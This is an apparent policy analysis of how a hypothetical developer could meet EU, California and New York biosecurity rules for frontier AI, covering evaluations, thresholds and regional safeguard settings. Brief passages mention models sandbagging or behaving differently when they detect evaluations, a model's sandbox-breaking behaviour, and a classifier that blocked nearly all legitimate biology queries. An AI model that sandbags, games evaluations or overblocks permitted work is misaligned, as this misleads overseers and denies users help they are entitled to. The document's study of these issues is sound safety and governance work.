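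Google DeepMind assesses whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Microsoft grades CBRN capability from low to critical. Meta judges risk by outcomes and reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as the spread of known biological weapons to less skilled actors. A model that sped up an already possible attack could meet the states' definition without reaching Meta's critical level.

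xAI's 2025 framework measured something else. Its criterion for release was that the model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This is a test of the safeguards, since a very capable model can pass it by refusing. State law separately requires developers to describe thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, so the refusal rate belongs in the mitigation row and the threshold row needs another entry.

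Safety frameworks change often, so every entry in a crosswalk should include the document's version and date. Otherwise, the team may compare current law with a promise the company has withdrawn.

### Why companies keep a voluntary policy as well

OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework alongside its compliance document, and Anthropic does the same with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws and does not depend on their compute thresholds. Anthropic says its policy sets out what best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements.

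Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the state framework protects the company from penalties for ambitious promises. If a developer puts an experimental biological safeguard in its state framework and the safeguard turns out not to work, the developer must either keep using it or publish a change with a justification within 30 days. If the safeguard appears only in the voluntary policy, the developer can drop it without that procedure. The separation can also help safety, because lawyers have less reason to cut everything uncertain from a voluntary policy, and the company can extend that policy to models the laws don't cover, such as Larkfield's smaller variant in California and New York.

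California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", including statements made outside the compliance framework, such as those in the voluntary policy. A company that claimed in its voluntary policy to screen every biology request, but screened only half, could face a penalty unless the claim was honest and reasonable at the time.

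OpenAI has also linked its compliance framework to its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It states that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. The California Attorney General could argue that this makes the appendix part of the framework that OpenAI must follow. A developer that wants to keep the two separate should copy what it needs into the compliance document instead of referring to the voluntary one.

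Critics worry that companies will cut their binding promises to the legal minimum and move the ambitious ones to a voluntary policy that nobody can enforce. Their reputations would suffer little, because they could still point to the voluntary policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify even the binding promises. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

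The minimum is also modest by design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. A framework that only meets the minimum therefore resembles what careful companies were already doing around 2025, which may be too little for a model that is much better at biology.

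Anthropic says the law requires what responsible developers were doing voluntarily, and "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond the legal requirements.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework, but only if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026 and publicly explained the changes (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that they included dropping a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Had the pledge been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have dropped it by much the same steps. The legal difference between the two documents is greater when a company breaks a promise without removing it. California can fine the company for breaking its compliance framework, but for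 the voluntary policy the state would have to prove that the company made a misleading statement.

The objection is therefore fairly strong for California and New York, but weaker for the EU, where the minimum should rise as practice improves. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If one developer's voluntary biological classifier proves much better than other developers', the AI Office can ask other signatories why they have nothing comparable.

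Outsiders can compare successive versions of a company's compliance framework and voluntary policy to check whether its enforceable commitments have shrunk. If a specific biological commitment moves from the framework to the policy, the company has made fewer enforceable promises, even if the two documents together are as long as before.

### The Oxford mapping of 2025

Before the EU duties took effect, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared industry practice with the Code's third draft. For each measure, it listed relevant passages from the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the report.

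For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This was useful evidence in the argument over whether the Code demanded things that no developer did, because it suggested that much of the Code turned promises that developers had already made into common ones. That also helps explain why most large developers were willing to sign.

The report does not show that any company complied. It expressly makes no judgement on legal compliance, and a relevant passage may be conditional, narrow or unsupported by practice. For example, five companies might mention outside biological testing when only one guarantees it. The row numbers also no longer match, because the final Code has ten safety and security commitments and the third draft had sixteen. Compliance teams can still use the report to find wording that other developers have published, then add the evidence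 and the marks themselves.

### False matches

The most likely mistake in mapping these laws onto each other is to treat the states' threshold of 50 casualties as equivalent to the EU's definition. Suppose a model helps several unconnected people make a toxin, and over a year there are six attacks with 20 casualties each. The total is 120, but the states would not count the attacks as a catastrophe on casualties alone, because no single incident exceeds 50. The EU has no such minimum, and harm that recurs because many people can use the same model is close to what the Act means by risk spreading at scale. A team that used 50 casualties as its trigger for assessing biological risk in Europe could therefore miss a risk the Act covers. OpenAI avoids this mistake by defining its term to include the risks in both laws.

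If a developer applies the wider definition everywhere and promises safeguards for all systemic risks in a merged framework, California might try to enforce that promise even for a risk outside the state's own definition. A court might reject the attempt, since the statute defines the framework in terms of catastrophic risks. The developer can avoid the dispute by labelling the procedures that exist only for the EU.

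The Code's description of CBRN risk includes accidents, while the states' biological category concerns weapons. If a legitimate laboratory followed a model's bad advice on containment and accidentally released a pathogen, only the EU text would clearly cover it. A crosswalk that matched the categories by the label "CBRN risk" would still mark this as common ground. The developer's biological tests may also miss this kind of accident if every test question assumes the user is an attacker.

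The state laws refer to "expert-level assistance", which describes the quality of the help, whoever receives it. OpenAI's second CBRN tier covers help to novices that resembles contact with a specialist, and its third covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The statutory phrase therefore fits the second tier better, and a team that matched it to the third because both mention experts would start its state-law assessment one tier too late.

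The measure of uplift can also differ. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were common. The states exclude information already available outside AI models, but do not set a baseline year. A model that repeated a detailed laboratory guide posted online in 2024 could therefore count as giving uplift on OpenAI's baseline but fall within the states' exclusion. OpenAI's test is more cautious in this case. Larkfield can use it for release decisions, but should not assume that everything it flags is legally a catastrophic risk.

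OpenAI also treats the EU's model report as SB 53's transparency report. The same biological findings can supply both, but the documents differ. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office must receive the model report before the model goes on the EU market. That report contains the details of the risk analysis and mitigations. The transparency report goes on a public website at or before release and needs only summaries of the assessments, but it must also include items such as the supported languages and a way to contact the developer. Larkfield would publish too much if it posted the model report, and it would not satisfy the AI Office or the Code if it sent only the transparency report.

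California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in two ways. For frameworks and incident reporting, the definition covers only frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. The whistleblower provisions refer to foundation models, with no compute threshold. Larkfield therefore doesn't need to publish a Californian transparency report for its smaller variant. But if a biologist on its safety team reasonably believes that the variant poses a catastrophic danger, she can report it to the Attorney General, and Larkfield may not punish her for doing so.

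## Testing biological capability once for several regulators

The threshold, evaluation and outside review rows of Larkfield's crosswalk depend on the same experiments. Regulators in the EU, California and New York all want to know how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model's ability is the same in all three places. The laws differ in how much proof they require and who reads it. Larkfield can therefore run one set of evaluations to the strictest standard, the Code of Practice's, and write shorter summaries of the results for California and New York. It would have to run China's refusal test separately.

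The campaign has to measure the model's biological capability with as few safeguards as possible, then measure how well the safeguards hold under attack. A developer that tests only the finished product can't separate the two, because a low score may reflect either limited capability or refusals.

### The biological levels developers use

To interpret a test score, a developer has to compare it with a defined level of danger. OpenAI's lowest CBRN tier, Tier 1, covers minimal advantage over public sources and minor help to experts. Its examples include step-by-step procedures with specific parameters, so a detailed protocol does not by itself put a model in Tier 2, which covers help to novices. Tier 3 covers models that help experts develop new threats and models that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention when connected to equipment.

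Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on one of Anthropic's models, describes CB-2 as the level at which a model lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires. Google DeepMind's entry below comes from its 2025 framework.

| Level | Who gets the help | What it helps them do | Compared with |
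|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Tier 2 | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Actors who otherwise lack the ability | Make known weapons | What they could do without the model |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | What they could do without the model |
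| OpenAI Tier 3 | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a novel threat, or complete the full cycle for a regulated or novel one | No baseline year |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Develop novel weapons | World-leading human specialists |

Tier 2 and CB-1 are similar enough that a model that reaches one will probably reach the other. Google DeepMind's level covers similar people but depends on the harm they could cause, so a model could help novices with a weak toxin without reaching that level. Tier 3 and CB-2 match less closely. A model that used a laboratory robot to synthesize a known, regulated pathogen would reach Tier 3 without designing anything novel. A model that helped an expert develop a new threat but could not replace the specialists on her team might also reach Tier 3 before CB-2.

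Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets it only if it could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists across the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though the new wording looks harder to meet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Readers therefore need the date of a "below CB-2" finding to know which threshold it refers to.

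Measuring uplift against OpenAI's 2021 baseline instead of current products can change the verdict on a model. Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmless practice task with the tools available in 2021, 25% with the chatbots already on sale, and 38% with a new model. The uplift is 28 percentage points on OpenAI's baseline and 13 points against current products. The fixed baseline stops a developer from approving one model after another on the grounds that each is only slightly better than the last. Larkfield can give its comparison group today's textbooks and websites but no AI. This comes close to the 2021 baseline, apart from information posted since then, and also fits the states' exclusion of information available outside AI models.

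### What the Code counts as evidence

In their guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen set out evaluation standards only under the Code, because they had none to report from SB 53. The full rules are in Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

The first of them concerns elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. The methods include better prompts, extra tools, more computing time per answer, and fine-tuning. A signatory must at least match a plausible attacker's effort. It must also match the way customers will use the model, so if Larkfield's customers will connect the model to software for designing DNA, the testers need that software too.

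The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this rule with what eight developers reported doing. It records the use in CBRN tests of pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task on 30% of attempts has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7^5). Pass@5 is suitable for estimating the danger from an attacker who can recognise the right answer among five, but it overstates the danger from a novice who cannot, so Larkfield should report the single-attempt score beside it.

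Testers also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only". Under the Code, testers should look for refusals and software faults that artificially lower the score. If a model refuses 40 of 100 virology questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, its raw score is 45%, but its score on the questions it answered is 75%. Testers may also need the model's written reasoning and internal activations, and the developer has to guard against theft while testers have them.

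The testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of biology. Under the Code, evidence of this expertise includes a relevant PhD, authorship of a widely used test, or three years' work in the field. The 20 business days the Code recommends apply to this team as well as to outside testers.

Independent external evaluators get the same access. They must have expertise in the risk they are testing, so expertise in cybersecurity does not qualify a firm to test biological risks. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without express permission. This protects the test, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them.

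A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator can use the exemption only if it searched early, for example through a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Starting the search after training ends would delay the launch by a month, even if nobody applied.

The model report must contain all the test results relevant to the risk, explain how the developer scored them, and include any available comparison with human performance. It must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place. Each relevant evaluation needs at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. A developer that kept only the final scores would have to run the tests again.

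### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The exemption from external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model applies to one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for cyber offence and not for biology. The reference must have been through the full assessment, with its report already at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The developer must also know it well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

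- the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm
- the new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk
- no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially raise the risk

The exception best suits Larkfield's smaller variant, which only the EU covers. If the variant scores below the main model on every biology benchmark and has the same safeguards, Larkfield can skip the external biological test. Larkfield must finish assessing the main model first, so it cannot use the exception to launch the variant before then. If Larkfield trains the variant heavily on virology papers and its scores rise above the main model's, the exception no longer applies. If the main model later turns out to be less safe than Larkfield thought, Larkfield has six months to find another reference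 model or do the work it skipped.

Anthropic already reasons similarly in its own policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the public account of the model's tests issued at launch, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. That conclusion would not be enough under the Code, because safeguards and access also count. If the reference model were open only to vetted laboratories and the new one to everybody, the new one could pose a higher risk even with equal biology scores.

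OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model further trained from GPT-5.5, shows why models are compared separately for each risk. OpenAI found the two models comparable outside biology and left those results out of the card. The new model is better at biology by design, so OpenAI had to run new biological tests.

### What California and New York require to be disclosed

On testing, California and New York require only a summary of the assessments, their results and third parties' role in them. Larkfield could satisfy this duty by running one weak multiple-choice test and summarising it honestly, unless it had promised more in its own framework.

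The evidence Larkfield gathers for the Code covers everything the states require, but Larkfield has to restate the conclusion. California regulators need to know whether the model poses a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and neither a virology benchmark score nor a Tier 2 classification alone answers that. Larkfield should explain what the test measured, what the results were, and why the remaining risk does or doesn't meet the statutory definition. It can use the same summary for New York.

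Larkfield also has to describe the result consistently. Suppose it writes in the model report that it could not rule out serious help to novices, but writes in the public summary that it found no significant uplift. Both statements could be true of one inconclusive trial, but the second would give Californians a more reassuring account than Brussels received, and both states penalise misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

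### Treating a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out

Biological tests are often inconclusive because good trials are small. Suppose Larkfield asks 40 novices to perform a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Six of the 20 who use the lightly guarded model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who use ordinary sources without AI. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +40. If Larkfield had set its threshold beforehand at an uplift of 25 points, it could not tell from this trial whether the model crossed it. With the same success rates, Larkfield would need about 130 people in each group to bring the top of the interval just under 25 points.

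OpenAI's rule of treating the threshold as crossed applies here. OpenAI also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. No statute contains the threshold rule, but the Code comes close by requiring a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail.

The rule keeps a developer from reaching different verdicts in different markets. Without it, Larkfield's lawyers could read the trial as too little evidence of a "material" risk in California, but as a warning that the EU's safety margin must account for. The company would then describe the same model as safe in one filing and possibly dangerous in another. If it treats the threshold as crossed everywhere, it can state in every filing that it could not rule out this capability and has applied the safeguards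 for it. Regulators can then concentrate on whether those safeguards are good enough, which is also easier to test.

Under this rule, Larkfield may restrict biologists' use of a model that would never have helped a novice, and it has less reason to run the larger trial that could show the model doesn't help novices. The rule is also much easier to follow at the lower level, where developers already have safeguards to switch on. At the level of novel weapons, crossing the threshold could mean withholding the model, and companies rely more on judgement there.

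### Results in recent system cards

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 is an early example of the rule. Anthropic released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of uplift that called for them.

By 2026, there was little dispute that the strongest models had reached the lower level. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model probably crossed CB-1. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. OpenAI placed GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at High but below Critical, the corresponding levels in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Weaker models can still fall short of the lower level: Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, though it said it was uncertain about this.

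The upper level, CB-2, has become the harder one to judge. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. But it said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under a strict rule that treats a level as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, such a close judgement would probably have counted as a crossing.

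The most recent figures come from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths.

- Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, against 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
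- In the bacteriophage scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the rare-earth scenario 14 of 16, said that they could not have finished in time without the model.
- No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. The estimated time saving is large, since 15 working days is more than seven times the 16 hours allowed, but participants were guessing about a task they had not tried unaided. The feasibility scores matter more here because CB-2 concerns replacing top specialists, and a model that helps people quickly produce an unworkable plan does not do that. Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations and cited literature that was only superficially relevant, which a leading specialist presumably would not do.

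thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what number would have changed it. That is a fair complaint, and one with legal weight in Europe, because the Code requires risk tiers to be measurable. Anthropic could answer it by fixing in advance the feasibility score at which it would treat CB-2 as crossed.

One round of capability testing can also cover two products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, and Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The capability result applies to both, but a developer has to test each product's safeguards separately by trying to break them.

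### Larkfield's calendar

The calendar runs for 30 business days from the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights that Larkfield intends to sell. The external test takes 20 of those days.

| Business day | Work |
|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Larkfield signs a biology evaluator, agrees security terms and tries out the tests on an earlier checkpoint |
| 0 | Engineers freeze the final checkpoint and record a digital fingerprint of the weights |
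| 1–10 | In-house biologists test the lightly guarded version |
| 1–20 | The external evaluator tests capability, then attacks the release safeguards |
| 11–20 | Larkfield attacks its own safeguards and checks the results for refusals and faults |
| 21–23 | The evaluator writes its report, and both sides look into any results that disagree |
| 24–26 | Larkfield Inc. and Larkfield Ireland decide whether the risk is acceptable |
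| 27–29 | The compliance team finishes the model report and prepares the state summaries from it |
| 30 | Larkfield sends the model report to the AI Office, publishes the transparency report and releases the model |

A checkpoint frozen on Monday 11 January 2027 could go on sale on Monday 22 February, ignoring public holidays. Larkfield must also confirm its EU framework at least two weeks before release, which means by working day 20. The trial with novices will not fit into six weeks, so Larkfield has to run it on an earlier checkpoint.

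The Code lets a signatory deliver the full model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. This gives Larkfield little extra time for testing, because a signatory must still send an interim report with a detailed justification for accepting the risk, and Larkfield cannot write that justification until the tests are over. The state transparency report is due at release either way.

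A bad result late in the test need not mean repeating all of it. If the evaluator gets past the output classifier on day 18, Larkfield can retrain the classifier and have the evaluator attack it again for perhaps a week. The capability tests need not be repeated, because the model's weights have not changed. If Larkfield retrains the model itself, it must show that the capability results still apply to the new checkpoint.

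### How a single campaign fails

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that their results no longer distinguish them. Saturation is most serious when a developer wants to rule out a capability. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a capability, but that passing them doesn't show that a model has it. Once every new model passes, the test provides almost no information about the next level. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's evaluations (*Section 2*), and developers have turned to trials with people, which are slow and small. In its review of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted this dependence on trials and found that the newest automated test for CB-2, an RNA design task, dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May. The Code also requires at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model reached OpenAI's Tier 3 would have to define a fourth.

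Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security reports that the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned a suspected evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. In biology tests, a model might perform below its true ability, which is called sandbagging. Fine-tuning on correct answers can reveal some of the hidden ability, which is one reason the Code mentions fine-tuning.

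The tested checkpoint may differ from the released model. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model, according to thezvi. That kind of mismatch is fairly harmless because the test overstates the danger. If Larkfield ran its novice trial in October and then trained the model on more biology, the trial would understate the danger. The fingerprint in the calendar lets Larkfield prove which weights each tester had. Larkfield should also run a short set of biology benchmarks on both checkpoints, and repeat at least part of the trial if the final one scores materially higher.

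Finally, one regulator may accept a justification that another finds weak. California and New York receive only a summary and have no evaluation standard to judge it by, so they may not question a low feasibility score from 16 participants. The AI Office can read the samples, ask for more and question why Larkfield treated 3 out of 10 as reassuring, and Larkfield could not defend itself by pointing out that California had not objected. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, which the European Commission describes as a way to apply the Code coherently, but the taskforce has no authority over the American states.

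The disagreement can then make Larkfield's American summaries incomplete. If the AI Office asks for a larger trial and it shows more uplift than the first, those summaries will omit the new result. Leaving them unchanged would be risky even if no state had asked a question. Larkfield can reduce this risk by writing the model report first, for the most sceptical reader it expects, and drawing every other summary from it.

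## Choosing one worldwide safeguard configuration or several regional ones

Suppose the AI Office reads Larkfield's model report and asks for a stricter biological classifier, while California and New York have no objection to the current one. Larkfield can tighten the classifier for every user or only for users in the EU. Its choice will affect how many legitimate biologists the classifier blocks, how much testing Larkfield pays for, and how easily an attacker can find a version of the model with weaker safeguards.

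### The options

With a single worldwide configuration, every member of the public gets the strictest setting that any regulator requires, so a student in Nairobi uses the same classifier as a student in Munich.

Larkfield could instead apply the same minimum safeguards everywhere and add stricter ones where a regulator wants them. How strict the minimum is matters more for safety than the additions do, because a determined attacker will look for the weakest version. If a developer sets each region's safeguards separately, the laxest region's safeguards become the minimum in practice.

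Larkfield could instead vary the safeguards by user, regardless of country. Anonymous users everywhere would get the strict classifier, and a vetted laboratory would get a more lenient one, whether in Boston or Lyon. This is called trusted access, and a developer can combine it with either of the other options.

### Telling regions apart

To run regional settings, Larkfield has to assign a region to each request before the classifier scores it. The easiest evidence to use is the billing country of the customer's payment card, perhaps checked against the internet address that sent the request. But free users have no card on file, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a request from Berlin look as if it came from Texas. Honest customers can also be assigned to the wrong region. If a Swiss drug company pays for its Basel scientists' access through an American subsidiary, the scientists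 will get the American setting.

Regional endpoints are server addresses for different parts of the world. Some business customers use them to keep their data in one region. Larkfield could put the stricter classifier on its European endpoint, but customers choose which endpoint their software calls. A start-up could connect its app to the American endpoint and sell the app in Berlin, and Larkfield would see only the start-up, not the app's users.

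Enterprise contracts are more reliable. They name the company, its permitted users and their permitted uses, and Larkfield can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. But they cover only the organisations willing to sign them, and a company with laboratories on three continents doesn't belong to one region.

Changing the classifier threshold by region is easy once the developer knows where a request comes from. If the classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, Larkfield might block requests that score at least 0.5 in the EU and at least 0.7 elsewhere. A wrong region label would apply the wrong threshold, so a request of unknown origin should get the strictest setting. Even with a relaxed threshold, the model will still refuse questions it has learned to refuse.

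In June 2026, the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not immediately verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models altogether, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. Separating users by nationality is harder than separating them by location, since a French citizen may live in Chicago and pay with an American card. Still, a developer that expects to need a legally reliable way to separate users should probably build identity checks before a government demands them.

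### The case for one configuration

The main argument for a single configuration is that biological harm crosses borders. Someone who gets help from the laxest regional version can release a pathogen anywhere, and a contagious one can spread to regions with stricter versions.

The legal definitions mostly cover harm that begins abroad. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is not limited to people in California. When Larkfield assesses catastrophic risk for its Californian framework, it therefore has to consider what users of its laxest configuration could do, even if no Californian can access it. The EU's definition requires a significant impact on the Union market, but an epidemic that began on another continent could easily have one. A regulator could therefore reasonably object to a setting that nobody in its territory uses.

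A second configuration also needs its own safeguard tests, because one layer of protection can hide faults in another. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found an example when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 26 October and 13 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants built on the same checkpoint, including one with full production safeguards and one with the biological classifiers switched off. One benchmark consisted of requests for help with evading screening.

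The production variants refused these requests throughout. But an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused them, so the model's own refusals were contributing very little. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If a developer had tested only the production version and later relaxed the classifiers in one region, users there could have received answers that testing had not revealed.

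Since the Western laws mostly regulate process and disclosure, they rarely force developers to use different filters in different regions. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI judges its safeguards by how much risk remains once they are in place. If that risk is too high, OpenAI either adds mitigations until the risk is acceptable or does not deploy the model.

Regional settings could also be hard to defend after an incident. If an attacker used Larkfield's American version, the California Attorney General would want to know why the European version was stricter. Larkfield could hardly argue that the stricter classifier was impractical when it was already running it in Europe.

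### The cost of using the strictest setting everywhere

A strict classifier blocks queries from many people who have no interest in weapons. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The system sent blocked queries to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework often got the weaker model.

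In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that requiring every developer to adopt safeguards like these would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The essay is polemical, but Anthropic had itself expected the launch settings to frustrate legitimate users. It judged that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

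Anthropic later rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% and still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. That somewhat weakens the case for regional settings, because a more accurate classifier can help legitimate users in every country. But as of August 2026, Fable 5 still sent requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

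Regulators may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political judgement. Two authorities could agree on the test results, and one could still accept a slightly higher chance of misuse in return for faster vaccine research. If Larkfield applies the stricter authority's decision everywhere, it restricts scientists elsewhere because of a decision their own government did not make.

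This objection is fair, but it also applies in the other direction. If one country chooses a lenient setting, people in other countries bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. The objection would be much stronger for a harm that stayed in the country where it started, such as the harm from bad advice about local law.

Regional settings are most useful as a temporary measure. If the AI Office ordered a change within days, Larkfield could tighten the European setting immediately, then test the change and decide whether to extend it.

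### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Biologists send Larkfield 10 million legitimate research queries a year, and attackers send 1,000 requests that would help them make a weapon. In each group, 30% come from Europe, 40% from North America and 30% from elsewhere. Larkfield can choose among three classifier settings:

| Setting | Legitimate queries blocked | Harmful requests missed |
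|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8% | 5% |
| Medium | 4% | 10% |
| Lenient | 1% | 25% |

Testing the model's capability costs $2 million a year, however many configurations there are. Testing the safeguards costs another $2 million for each configuration.

If Larkfield uses the strict setting everywhere, it pays $4 million for testing, wrongly blocks 800,000 research queries and misses 50 harmful requests. If it uses the strict setting in Europe, the medium one in North America and the lenient one elsewhere, it pays $8 million for testing, wrongly blocks 430,000 research queries (240,000 + 160,000 + 30,000) and misses 130 harmful requests (15 + 40 + 75).

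If 20% of the harmful requests from Europe and North America reach the lenient version through VPNs or resellers, that version receives 440 harmful requests instead of 300, and the total missed rises to 154.

The table adds two alternatives. The common floor uses the medium setting everywhere except Europe, which keeps the strict one. The vetted option uses the strict setting for the public everywhere and the lenient one for approved organisations. Approved organisations send 60% of the research queries and 2% of the harmful requests, the latter through rogue staff or stolen passwords. Vetting them costs $1.5 million a year.

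| Option | Yearly cost | Research queries wrongly blocked | Harmful requests missed, nobody moves | Harmful requests missed, 20% move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strict configuration | $4 million | 800,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Three regional configurations | $8 million | 430,000 | 130 | 154 |
| Common floor, stricter in Europe | $6 million | 520,000 | 85 | 88 |
| Strict for the public, lenient if vetted | $7.5 million | 380,000 | 54 | 54 |

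The three regional configurations wrongly block 370,000 fewer queries from biologists than the single strict one, but they let through 104 more harmful requests when 20% move. That is about 3,600 fewer blocked research queries for each extra harmful request. Most of those harmful requests would probably not lead to an attack, since the attacker still needs a laboratory and some skill, but a single successful attack could do more harm than all the lost research time.

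Most of the extra misses come from the laxer settings. Movement between regions adds only 24, but it matters a great deal to the AI Office. The strict classifier misses 15 of the 300 harmful requests that start in Europe if nobody moves. If 20% move, 27 get through, even though Larkfield uses the classifier the AI Office asked for.

The 20% figure is probably also too low for the attackers who matter most, because people with the skills to culture a pathogen can presumably use a VPN. If all the harmful requests went to the lenient version, it would miss 250 of them, compared with at most 100 under the common floor.

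The vetted option does better than the regional one on every measure here, but that result depends on numbers I chose, especially the share of research that comes from approved organisations.

The vetted-account option blocks fewer queries than the regional option only if vetted organisations send more than about 53% of the research queries. If they sent 30%, Larkfield would wrongly block 590,000 research queries. The safety advantage is more robust, since the vetted-account option would miss as many harmful requests as the regional one only if more than half of all harmful requests came through vetted accounts.

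Given these numbers, Larkfield should use one strict public configuration and put its effort into vetting laboratories. If it couldn't vet enough of them, the common floor would be the next best choice.

### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide even though no other government requires it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. A company that must meet a strict European standard may find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make a separate version for other markets.

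*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the theory to the proposed AI Act. It distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products outside the EU, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the rules. It tentatively predicts both for parts of the Act, but it was written before the Act included its present duties for general-purpose models. The choice of safeguard configuration concerns the *de facto* effect, for which Bradford gives five conditions.

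The EU market, with about 450 million residents, is large enough that most large developers will accept considerable costs to sell there. However, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that four large developers had delayed or withheld 11% of their releases in the EU.

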